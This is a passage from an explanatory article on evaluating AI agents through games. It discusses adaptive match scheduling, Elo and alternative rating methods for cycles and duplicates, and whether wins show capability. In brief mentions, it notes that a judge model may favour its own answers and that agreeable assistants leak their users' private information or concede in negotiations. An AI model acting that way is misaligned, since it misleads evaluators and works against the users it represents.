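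The scheduler works on one game at a time. It starts with a target for each pair, which is 40 matches in most games, 80 in Bargaining and Four in a Row, and 200 in poker. As results come in, it fits Bradley-Terry ratings and calculates its confidence q that the higher-rated model really is the stronger one:

$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

Here d is the gap between the two ratings, V is the variance of that gap, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. If q is 0.95 or less, the pair keeps its full target. Above 0.95, the scheduler keeps only this fraction of it:

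$$1 - \left(\frac{q - 0.95}{0.05}\right)^3$$

At a confidence of 0.98, the pair keeps 78% of its target. At 0.99 it keeps 49%, and the target falls to zero as confidence approaches 1. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played about 96% of their full targets, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%.

The ratings depend on each model's results against every opponent. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, the ratings can therefore place A above C with near certainty after A and C have met only a few times. The scheduler then skips further matches between A and C. This is efficient if transitivity holds, but those matches are needed to show whether C has a strategy that beats A.

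A few surprising results would not change which matches the scheduler chooses. Suppose A is rated 400 points above C, and each has played 400 matches against well-matched opponents. If A then lost seven matches in a row to C, the fitted gap would shrink by less than 30 points, and the scheduler would still give a probability of nearly 1 that A was stronger. Pairs rated at least 400 points apart in a game played about seven matches against each other on average. An agent like the Go program that beats KataGo and loses to novices would get a low rating from its other results, and its wins against the champion would look like a short run of luck.

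The design handles cycles among closely rated agents better. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three do equally well against everyone else, their ratings will be about the same, so the scheduler will play all three pairings in full. But 40 matches per pairing can confirm a cycle only if each winner takes at least 27.

### What the checks on the scheduler can show

The researchers tested the scheduler in simulations with up to 50 models. When it was more than 95% confident about a pair, it had the order right 99.87% of the time. But the simulations gave each model a single strength, so they contained no real cycles and couldn't test whether the scheduler would miss one.

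They also tested the scheduler on recorded games, but only in chess. In an earlier tournament, 18 models had played all 153 pairings, for a total of 6,120 games. Each time the scheduler requested a game, the researchers supplied the result of a real one from these records. It needed 1,462 games on average and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly over all pairs.

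The scheduler passed this test, which is a fair check of whether it recovers the ranking. The test is not good at detecting upsets, because the researchers compared the order of the ratings before and after, not who won each pairing. If a low-rated model had beaten a high-rated one in most of their 40 games, both sets of ratings could still have placed them in the same order. Chess also makes the test easier to pass, because these models' chess ratings are spread over more than 1,600 points. The researchers did no such check for Poker and Bargaining, where opponents' habits matter more.

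Another experiment suggests that a single number does not fully describe the models. The researchers removed each model in turn and simulated adding it back with the scheduler, drawing results from its fitted rating in each game. The three top models' combined ratings ended 61 to 71 points too low. Using expected scores instead of random results barely changed this, so luck was not the cause. Each model's strength varies between games, so its combined rating depends on how many of its matches are against close opponents, and the scheduler favours such matches.

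### Adding a random sample of full pairings

An evaluator could keep most of the savings and still look for upsets by playing some randomly chosen pairs in full, whatever their ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) offers a precedent. It compares ways of choosing which tests to run next, and one of them usually picks from a reduced set of tasks but picks from all of them 5% of the time.

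A 5% sample of pairings would cover about 330 of the 6,679 combinations of pair and game in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*. It would add roughly 12,000 games and reduce the saving from 61.7% to about 58.6%. Forty matches are enough to detect a large upset. A model rated 400 points above its opponent should win about 36 of them, so winning 20 or fewer would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

The evaluator could also use the sample to estimate how often the ratings are wrong about who beats whom, which is not possible with the scheduler's own data. If the ratings were wrong about none of the 330 pairings, the evaluator could be 95% confident that they are wrong about fewer than one in 100 of all pairings.

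A single upset can prove that a cycle exists. Suppose every pair has a winner, and A beats at least as many opponents as C but loses to C. Then some agent B must lose to A and beat C, which completes a cycle. Otherwise, C would beat A and everyone A beats, so C would beat more opponents than A. After finding an upset, the evaluator can look for agents that seem to lose to A and beat C, and play those pairings in full too.

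Random sampling is much less useful for finding rare weaknesses. If only one of the 741 pairs in a game produces an upset, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it. Finding a weakness like KataGo's takes a deliberate search, such as training an opponent to beat that particular system.

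## Ratings that assume one order, and ratings that do not

An evaluator who has confirmed a cycle still has to decide how to rate the agents in it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and every pair plays equally often. As in the earlier 90% cycle, Elo rates all three equally, so it predicts a 50% chance of winning for each agent in every pairing. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues conclude in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that Elo has no predictive power in such a game.

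### How a copy changes the ratings

Equal ratings at least favour no player. But suppose someone enters a second, identical copy of B, so the two copies split their matches evenly.

| | Against A | Against each B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| **Each B** | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| **C** | 80% | 20% | – | 40% |

A now has the best record and C the worst, though no agent has changed. The best-fitting Elo ratings put A 53 points above B and C 53 points below it. They predict that A beats C in 65% of matches, but A wins only 20%. With ten copies of B, A would win about 75% of its matches and C about 25%. Extra copies of A would give C the best record.

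Exact copies are rare, but pools often contain several versions of one model, which may play similarly. A plain average treats every entry as an equally likely opponent, as *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out. A company that enters five similar models therefore affects everyone's average five times as much as a company that enters one.

### Splitting results into an ordered part and a cyclic part

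Balduzzi and colleagues show how to divide a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they cannot. The table needs a margin m for every pair, such as the average lead in points, with A's margin over B equal to minus B's margin over A. Each agent's rating is its average margin over the whole pool of n agents, counting zero against itself:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j m_{ij}$$

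The ordered part of i's margin over j is rᵢ − rⱼ, and the rest is the cyclic part. Suppose A leads B by an average of 0.3 points per match, B leads C by 0.1 and A leads C by 0.1. The ratings are then 0.133 for A and −0.067 for both B and C.

| Pairing | Margin | Ordered part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B over C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C over A | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

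A leads B and C, and B leads C, so the ranking has no cycle, but the remainder is still a cycle of size 0.1. A cyclic part therefore shows only that the margins are not simple differences in rating. *On the Limitations of Elo* draws the same distinction, arguing that real games are often transitive without being additive.

The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the margins, so the cyclic part's share of the total is a natural measure of how cyclic a table is. Here the squared margins total 0.11, and the cyclic part contributes 0.03, or 27%.

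For win rates, Balduzzi and colleagues use log odds as the margin. An 80% win rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the margin is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. In the 80% cycle, each agent's margins cancel, so all the ratings are zero and the whole table is cyclic. Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if the log odds around every trio sum to zero, and around this cycle they sum to 4.16.

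Like Elo, the split depends on the pool and is sensitive to noise. Adding the second copy of B raises A's rating from 0 to 0.35 and lowers C's to −0.35, which makes part of a pure cycle look like an order. If each margin in the first example had a standard error of 0.1, chance alone would typically produce a cyclic part of about 0.06, so a value of 0.1 would be weak evidence of a real cycle.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) contrasts this approach, which removes an ordered part before looking for cycles, with the disc decomposition in *On the Limitations of Elo*, which does not assume an ordered part. The disc decomposition breaks a game into simple components. At most one of these components is ordered, and any number can be cyclic.

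Researchers have proposed several ratings that handle cycles or copies differently from Elo. These ratings measure different things, so they can disagree even when the results contain no noise.

| Method | What the rating measures |
|---|---|
| Multidimensional Elo | The chance of winning each pairing, including pairings in a cycle |
| Nash averaging | Results against the mix of agents that nobody can beat on average |
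| AlphaRank | How often an agent would be in use if users kept switching to agents that beat their current one |
| Copeland | The number of opponents an agent beats |
| Ranked pairs | Position in an order built from the clearest wins |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | Position in an order that contradicts as few results as possible |
| Equilibrium ratings | Results against strong models on prompts that separate them |

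### Multidimensional Elo

Multidimensional Elo, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, keeps the ordinary rating and adds a position on a plane. With ratings in log-odds units and coordinates (xᵢ, yᵢ) for agent i, the simplest version predicts:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j)}}$$

The extra term is positive when j is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i, and negative when j is less than half a turn clockwise. The formula can therefore represent the cycle if A, B and C have equal ratings and are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1.265, with A at (1.265, 0), B at (−0.63, 1.10) and C at (−0.63, −1.10). For A against B, the extra term is 1.265 × 1.10, or about 1.39, which is the log odds of an 80% win rate. The term has the same value for B against C and C against A, so the formula gives B and C the same 80% win rate in those pairings.

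Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on eight Go programs. Three of them formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that used a value network, a version that used a policy network, and an older program called Zen.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

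Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo picked the right one every time.

Some of this improvement is automatic, because a model with three numbers per agent will fit almost any table better than a model with one. Three agents have only three pairings, so nine numbers can easily fit noise. The method is more informative in a large pool, such as one with 39 agents, where 117 numbers must fit 741 pairings, and when the evaluator checks its predictions on matches left out of the fit.

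It also does not identify the best model, so an evaluator who wants a ranking must still use the ordinary ratings rᵢ. These come from averages over the pool, so adding a second copy of B still raises A's rating and lowers C's.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent does not change the ratings. They imagine two players who each choose an agent, or a random mix of agents, to play for them. A player's payoff is the log odds that its agent beats the other player's. At the equilibrium of this game, each player uses a mix that no agent can beat on average. Several mixes may qualify, so the method takes the most even one. An agent's rating is its average log odds of winning against that mix.

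In the 80% cycle, the equilibrium mix is a third each of A, B and C, and all three agents are rated zero. Adding a second copy of B changes the mix to a third A, a third C and a sixth for each B, but every rating is still zero because the two copies share the weight that B had alone.

The drawback is that a small change in results can make the ratings jump. Suppose C's win rate against A falls from 80% to 51%, while the other two pairings stay at 80%. The cycle remains, so the three ratings are still equal. But if A wins 51% of its matches against C, A beats everyone and the mix consists entirely of A. C is now almost level with A, but B drops to a rating of −1.39, the log odds of its 20% win rate against A, even though none of B's results has changed. Telling a 51% win rate from 50% takes about 9,600 matches by the usual 5% standard, so in most tournaments luck would decide which of these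 rankings appears.

When one agent beats all the others, Nash averaging rates the others only by their results against that agent. In the example where A beats B by 0.3 and C by 0.1, and B beats C by 0.1, Nash averaging gives A zero, C −0.1 and B −0.3. C therefore ranks above B, even though B beats C.

The same method can rank agents on a set of tasks, with one player choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They take this to mean that claims of better-than-human play came from a test suite with too many games suited to machines.

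That conclusion depends on letting an adversary choose the tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports counterintuitive effects from Nash averaging, and Balduzzi and colleagues themselves call it "a harsh master". An evaluator who cares about typical performance has no particular reason to give the hardest tasks the most weight.

Nash averaging also needs a zero-sum table, so an evaluator who uses it on negotiations must first convert the payoffs into wins or margins. With the three agents that divide 100 points, the evaluator could score each match by the difference in payoffs. The hardliner and the fair player never earn less than their opponents, so they share the equilibrium mix. The maximiser comes last with −20, even though it earns the most points when agents meet every type equally often.

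### AlphaRank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, took their method from models of evolution. It works in four steps:

- Start with a population of m individuals that all use the same agent.
- Switch one individual to another agent, chosen at random.
- Let individuals copy each other, with a bias towards the agent that scores better, until one of the two agents has taken over the population.
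- Repeat this indefinitely and record the share of time the population spends on each agent.

These shares are the ratings. If the newcomer's payoff exceeds the incumbent's by d, its chance of taking over is:

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\alpha d}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha d}}$$

If the two payoffs are equal, the chance is 1/m. The number α sets how strongly individuals favour the better agent. In the 80% cycle, A's payoff against B is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, so d is 0.6. With 50 individuals and α set to 1, a single A has a 45% chance of taking over a population of Bs, while a single B has almost no chance against a population of As. The population therefore moves from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B. It spends a third of its time on each agent, so the three tie.

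Adding a second copy of B breaks the tie. When the whole population is C, twice as many newcomers can displace it, so C lasts half as long. The shares become 40% for A and 20% each for C and the two Bs. AlphaRank can represent a cycle, but copies still distort the shares it assigns.

The choice of α matters a lot when agents are closely matched. Suppose one agent beats another 51% of the time, so d is 0.02. With α at 1, the better agent has a 3.1% chance of taking over and the worse one 1.2%. With α at 50, the chances are 63% and almost zero, so a tiny lead becomes decisive. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes the usual practice of raising α until the ratings stop changing. But researchers have to estimate payoffs from a limited number of matches, and when α is that large, being wrong about which agent is slightly ahead can reorder the agents.

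AlphaRank's main advantage is that it handles general-sum games. In a game with buyers and sellers, each role has its own population, and a newcomer spreads if it earns more than the incumbent against the same opponents, even if they earn more than it does. The method also avoids computing a Nash equilibrium, which is intractable in large general-sum games. But it has to consider every combination of agents, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of players. With 39 models and two roles there are 1,521 combinations, while with eight models and eight separate roles there are almost 17 million.

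### Voting rules

Another approach treats each result as a vote for the winner over the loser and applies a rule for counting votes. Copeland's rule ranks agents by how many opponents they beat, counting a tie as half. In the 80% cycle, each agent beats one opponent, so all three tie. With a second copy of B, A beats both copies and scores 2, each B beats C and ties with the other B to score 1.5, and C beats only A and scores 1. The ranking becomes A, B, C, as it does under Elo. Copeland's rule also ignores the size of a win, so a 51% win rate counts as much as 99%.

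The ranked pairs rule adds results to the ranking from most to least lopsided, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Suppose A beats B 81% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 79%. The rule keeps the first two results and discards the third, so the order is A, B, C. Adding a copy of B would not change this order, because the copy would have the same results as B.

But if A beats B 79% of the time and C beats A 81%, the rule discards A's win over B instead. The order becomes B, C, A, and A falls from first to last because two win rates each moved by two percentage points. After 100 matches per pair, the standard error of each win rate is about four points, twice the size of those changes.

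An agent that beats every other agent head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and many voting rules aim to rank it first. Elo sometimes fails to do so. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five votes. Two rank the agents A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so C is the Condorcet winner. But A beats B by five votes to none, and Elo ranks A first because A wins seven of its ten comparisons while C wins only six.

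There is no cycle here, and choosing either C or A is defensible. C is better for someone who wants an agent that beats each rival more often than not, and A is better for someone who wants the most wins against the pool.

Soft Condorcet Optimization, the method that Lanctot and colleagues propose, looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest results. It gives each agent a rating θ within fixed limits and adds up a penalty for every result:

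$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_{\text{winner}} - \theta_{\text{loser}})/\tau}}$$

The penalty is close to 0 when the winner's rating is much higher than the loser's, and close to 1 when it is much lower. The constant τ sets how sharply the penalty changes in between. Because no single result can add more than 1 to the total, the total is roughly the number of results that the ranking gets wrong. Elo's penalty has no upper limit, so confident mistakes have much more influence on its ratings.

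In the 80% cycle, this difference leads the method to choose one of three equally good orders instead of reporting a tie. With 100 matches per pair, three equal ratings receive a penalty of 150 points. Ratings spread far apart in the order A, B, C receive only 120, because they get 20 matches wrong in each of two pairings and 80 in the third. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B receive the same penalty as A, B, C, so the choice among the three can depend on chance during fitting. Adding a second copy of B makes A, B, C the best order, because each of the other two now contradicts the majority of results in two pairings instead of one.

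Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest possible rating at the true minimum of the total penalty, but finding that minimum can be hard. In tests on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources, their standard fitting method put the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time in every group with up to 500 candidates, but only 56% of the time in larger ones.

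### Ratings that also choose the prompts

A test can contain redundant questions as well as redundant agents. On Chatbot Arena, users submit the prompts, and many prompts may test the same skill. Voting rules that treat each prompt as a vote offer little protection against this redundancy. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that some rules ignore copies of a candidate, but that ignoring copies of a vote would defeat the purpose of voting.

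Their alternative is a game with three players. The king picks a model, the rebel picks a model to beat it, and a third player picks a prompt. The king scores up to 1 when a judge prefers its model's answer. The rebel gets the opposite score, but always loses 1 if it picks the same model as the king. The third player scores when the prompt separates the two answers, whichever is better. At equilibrium, a model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it, so the best models have a rating of zero and the rest have negative ratings.

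If the matches in the 80% cycle represent results on a single prompt, the king and the rebel both mix A, B and C, and the three models tie. They still tie if a second copy of B is added.

Such a game can have many equilibria, and the choice between them can let copies affect the ratings again. A standard method starts with every player choosing evenly among its options and traces how their choices change as randomness falls to zero. If a player has one option A and four copies of B, an even start gives A a probability of 20%, instead of the 50% it would have with a single B. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the payoffs of every pair of options. Options with identical payoffs count as one, and options with similar payoffs count as partly the same.

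The test used 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Adding 250 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had itself done badly lowered its Elo rank a long way, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even with 500 copies. The judge may well have favoured its own answers, which makes the ranking an unreliable guide to the models but does not affect the comparison between rating methods. The guarantee for equilibrium ratings covers only exact copies, though with near-copies the rankings changed only gradually.

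Ratings can also influence what developers build. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. The models increasingly specialised in skills that happened to be common in the initial prompts when Elo was used, but kept improving across different skills when equilibrium ratings were used.

The method needs a large number of verdicts because it compares every model's answer with every other model's on every prompt. With 17 models, 500 prompts and eight verdicts per comparison, it needs 544,000. A small set of prompts also has most of the influence on the ratings. The ranking also depends on the type of equilibrium used, as one type tied three models for first place while another separated them.

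An evaluator who runs several games could treat each game as a prompt. The ratings would then depend mostly on the games that separate the strongest models, and adding a second game similar to poker would not give poker double weight.

### One tournament scored several ways

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) scored one tournament by several of these methods. In their game, a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It writes to a receiver, which can check a few of the claims before estimating all the facts. The receiver earns points for accuracy and loses points for checking. The sender gains from accurate estimates of some facts and flattering estimates of others, so the game is general-sum.

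Five models played both roles, with 90 episodes for each pairing of sender and receiver at each size. The table shows which model ranked first under each method. Regret is the largest gap, across opponents, between a model's payoff and the best model's payoff in the same episodes. Worst case is a model's payoff against its most difficult opponent.

| | Sender, 12 facts | Receiver, 12 facts | Sender, 24 facts | Receiver, 24 facts |
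|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | Kimi K2 | GPT-5-mini | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Bradley-Terry | Kimi K2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Regret | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Worst case | Kimi K2 | GPT-5-mini | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5-mini |
| AlphaRank | Kimi K2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5-mini |

The methods agree only on the best sender with 24 facts. With 12 facts, GPT-5-mini had an average payoff of 0.56 as a receiver and Gemini had 0.52, but AlphaRank gave Gemini practically all the weight because Gemini was the best receiver against Kimi and Kimi was the best sender against Gemini. AlphaRank in effect counts only results against Kimi, while the average counts all five senders equally.

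With 24 facts, no pair of models was stable in this way. Gemini was the best receiver against Grok, but Kimi was the best sender against Gemini. GPT-5-mini was the best receiver against Kimi, and Grok was the best sender against GPT-5-mini, so the best responses formed a cycle. AlphaRank gave GPT-5-mini 56% of the receivers' weight and Gemini 44%, and gave Grok 59% of the senders' weight and Kimi 41%.

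This is a cycle of best replies between two roles, not a set of agents that beat one another in a circle. It may also be partly due to chance. Mahmud and colleagues say that AlphaRank independently corroborates the cycle, but it used the same payoffs, so any noise in them would affect both analyses. They also set AlphaRank's α to 50, which makes a payoff advantage of 0.02 practically decisive. Grok and Kimi's average payoffs as senders differed by only 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1.

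The choice of method affects which model leads overall. If we average the two roles and both sizes, Grok has the highest Bradley-Terry score, narrowly ahead of GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini has the higher average payoff. Both methods rank GPT-4.1-mini as the weakest receiver. It averaged −0.20 with 12 facts and 0.02 with 24, while every other model averaged at least 0.36.

Rating methods also tend to agree when one group of agents is clearly better. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025) compared language-model agents that did and did not revise their own prompts after discussions. Elo, AlphaRank and a Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties all favoured the agents that revised their prompts.

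### The case for keeping Elo

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, ranked search algorithms with AlphaRank and Soft Condorcet Optimization instead of Elo because cycles might have distorted Elo ratings. But Elo has practical advantages that most alternatives lack. An evaluator can update it after every match with one line of arithmetic, and it gives a win probability for every pairing, which Copeland's rule and AlphaRank do not. When the results have a consistent order, as they did in Kaggle's Werewolf tournament, a more complicated method may add little.

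Elo also performs well in practice. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), Lanctot and colleagues compared 17 ways of ranking agents. In each round, a method received two agents' scores on one task and updated its ranking. The researchers used simulated scores for eight agents on 50 tasks, and scores based on published results for eight agents on 57 Atari games. The table shows the share of agent pairs that each method ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 rounds.

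| | Simulated tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Copeland | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Ranked pairs | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 10.6% |

Elo was close to the best method in both settings, and the researchers call it "a consistently reliable choice". Average score did best on the simulated tasks but very badly on Atari, where scores from different games are hard to compare. Elo avoids this problem because it depends only on which agent scored higher.

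The comparison cannot show how much harm cycles do, because the researchers gave each setting a single correct ranking. In the simulation, they chose a true order and generated tasks that departed from it at random. For Atari, they defined the correct order as the one that disagrees least with the individual games. Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to find nearly the same order, so its lead on Atari is expected. The poor score for Nash averaging shows only that it is unsuited to recovering a typical order, which is not its purpose.

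Elo's disadvantage is also small in a much larger set of real games. In their 2024 paper, Lanctot and colleagues ranked 52,958 people who had played the seven-player board game Diplomacy online, then used the rankings to predict the order of finish in 3,000 other games. Elo and Copeland's rule each got 39.7% of pairs wrong, compared with 38.6% for Soft Condorcet Optimization. Even this gap may be slightly overstated, because the 38.6% figure comes from the best point in a fitting run, judged on the same 3,000 games. Ranked pairs was too slow to run on so many players.

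Soft Condorcet Optimization had a clearer advantage over Elo when data were sparse and uneven. In simulated tournaments that matched 20 agents by similar skill, it came closer to the true ranking when at least 59% of pairs had never met. Many gaming platforms also match players by skill, and skipping matches between players with very different ratings produces this kind of data.

An evaluator can also keep Elo and correct for copies directly. If each B in the working example counts as half an opponent, A, B and C all average 50% again. The evaluator then has to decide which models are similar enough to count as one opponent, and can compare their results against everyone else to do so. The evaluator also needs to check for cycles separately, by publishing each pair's actual win rate beside the one Elo predicts. In the 80% cycle, every prediction would be wrong by 30 percentage points.

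## What a win or a loss shows about capability

A rating summarises who won, by whatever method the evaluator chose. To conclude from "A beat B" that A is the more capable agent, the evaluator also has to assume four things:

- Both agents pursued the goal by which the evaluator scored them.
- The game rewards the ability that the evaluator wants to measure.
- A would also do better than B against other opponents.
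- The result was not luck.

More matches can rule out luck, but not the other explanations for a result. If A plays cautiously because it misunderstood its goal, it will keep doing so however many matches it plays.

### Whether both agents pursued the stated goal

In Kaggle's tournaments, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues spelled out the goal for each game. In poker, they instructed the model to maximise its expected winnings, starting from game-theoretic strategy and departing from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. If a model were protecting its chips instead, we could learn little about its skill from its losses. They included "Play your strongest move" in the chess prompt because a model might otherwise play as if the game were a friendly one.

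Stating a goal does not guarantee that a model will pursue it well. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same poker prompt as the other models but played as if it were protecting its chips, and it finished eighth of ten. When it could open the betting, it raised with 53% of its hands, compared with 92% for GPT-5.2. When its opponent opened with a raise, it folded 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Gemini may have misjudged which hands were worth playing, or it may have kept a habit of caution despite the instruction. An evaluator could tell it to play more hands and see whether its results improve.

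The problem is worse in negotiation, because developers train assistants to be agreeable. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the openness and eagerness to agree that make a model a pleasant assistant also make it a poor representative. It may reveal its user's private information without being asked, or give in as soon as the other side resists. Such a model will look weak at bargaining even if it could reason its way to better terms.

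A user may also want an agent that accepts a lower payoff. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) argues that bargaining should also be judged by fairness, satisfaction and trustworthiness. A shopkeeper who hopes for repeat business might prefer an agent that offers a fair price immediately to one that pushes every customer for the highest price. But this justifies a lower payoff only if the agent's goal was left unspecified. An agent that was told to maximise its payoff has failed at its task if it reveals its price limit, even if it was pleasant to deal with.

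Hua and colleagues also tested how far training could change these habits. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each of six negotiation and scheduling tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for the user.

| | Qwen3-4B before training | Qwen3-4B after training | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Haggling over second-hand goods | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
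| Buying from a seller with a hidden limit | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Average of all six tasks | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

After training, 78% of the buyer's first offers were below its target price, up from 3%.

The original model's low scores were clearly not a limit on what a model of that size could do. But the experiment does not prove that the original model could already bargain well but didn't. Training may have taught it something new, and for the two price-haggling tasks the researchers first had it imitate example negotiations. Each high score also comes from a copy trained for that one task, and training on some tasks brought no improvement on others, so matching GPT-5.2 here does not make Qwen3-4B as capable as GPT-5.2.

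A model's style can also change depending on what it is rewarded for in training. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes two larger Qwen models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Imitation roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then increased the number of deals again but reduced their share of the gains. An evaluator would therefore have found the same model tough in negotiation after the first stage and more accommodating after the second.

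### Whether the game rewards the ability in question

Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the Kaggle chess and Werewolf tournaments but did poorly in poker. GPT-5.2 won the poker tournament and came fourth in chess. "Strategic reasoning" is therefore too broad a term for what any one of these games measures.

Winning even a single game can require several abilities. The chess prompt does not list the legal moves, and a model that proposes four illegal moves in a row loses. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five retries per game, while the best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2. In games with many retries, most came late in the game, when positions were less familiar. Some of the weaker models' losses may therefore reflect trouble keeping track of the board more than poor planning. An evaluator interested only in planning could list the legal moves in the prompt and see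 whether the ranking changes.

A model can also win despite making bad decisions. A poker player that ignores its cards, for example, can still win when they happen to be good. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three open models on five small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker, and compared each decision with a computed, near-perfect strategy. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, that strategy adjusted its moves to the situation. In 10 of those 38, the language model chose the same move whenever it had the same legal moves, whatever cards or other information it had.

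This behaviour arose partly because the models were set to always choose their most probable next word. When Kingston and colleagues allowed a little randomness, the number of combinations with fixed moves fell from 16 to 5, out of a slightly larger set of 46. They recommend repeating a test at a second randomness setting before treating its result as a property of the model, and publishing the score that chance would produce. The models were small, so fixed moves may be much rarer in leading ones.

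Negotiation games also reward different abilities depending on their rules. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) compares several algorithms on artificial games and on games based on real climate negotiations. No algorithm was best in every game, and different payoff structures favoured different ways of valuing a partial agreement. A win in one negotiation game is therefore weak evidence of general negotiating ability.

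### Whether the result holds against other opponents

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested whether success against one group of opponents predicts success against another. The game was a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, in which a player who draws the exploding card without a defence loses. Ananda Kumar trained programs to play it and ran a tournament with 50 of them. The top 20 then played each other again, 2,000 games per pair, and played 200 games each against two open language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B.

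The programs won between 83% and 93% of their games against the language models. But how a program ranked against the other programs did not predict how well it did against the language models. The rank correlation was −0.12 when the programs were ranked by opponents beaten and −0.28 when they were ranked by an Elo-style rating. The three programs that did best against the language models finished 16th, 17th and 20th against the other programs.

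With only 20 programs, both negative correlations are compatible with no correlation or a weak positive one. All 20 programs were also far stronger than the language models, and a pool with a wider range of skill would probably show a clearer relationship. Still, an evaluator could not have used the tournament ranking to find the program that was best against language models.

The three programs had trained more often against a fixed set of outside opponents, while the others had played more of their games against earlier versions of themselves. Ananda Kumar suggests that training against outside opponents prepared the three for unfamiliar play but worsened their results against similar programs. That is plausible, but each version of the method had only one training run, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

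The tournament rankings also depended on how success was measured. Ranking the 50 programs by opponents beaten instead of games won moved 23 of them by two or more places. The program with the highest share of games won, 58.5%, came eighth by opponents beaten. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The program that won the later playoff was much steadier, winning between 49% and 70% of its games against each opponent.

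Among the top 20 programs, the lower-rated one clearly won the series in 26 of 190 pairings. Even if the two programs in every pairing were equally strong, luck would produce about five such results, so most of the 26 were probably not due to luck. In 15% of trios, the results formed a cycle (A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A), though some of these cycles will be due to luck because many pairings were close.

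Testing against a single opponent is even riskier. Qwen won exactly half its games against a player that moved at random, but 74% against a program that followed hand-written rules. An evaluator who used only the random player would have concluded that Qwen had no skill at the game.

### Counterparts with known goals and rules

An evaluator can remove some of this uncertainty by replacing the opposing model with a program whose goals and rules the evaluator knows. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated a price with such a program. The program has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Formulas then determine its next offer and the probability that it accepts an offer or walks away. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages but cannot change its moves.

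Every model played the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in the results are much easier to attribute to the models. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. In the rest, a model's average share of the available gain equals its agreement rate times its average share in completed deals.

| | Agreement rate | Share in completed deals | Share overall |
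|---|---|---|---|
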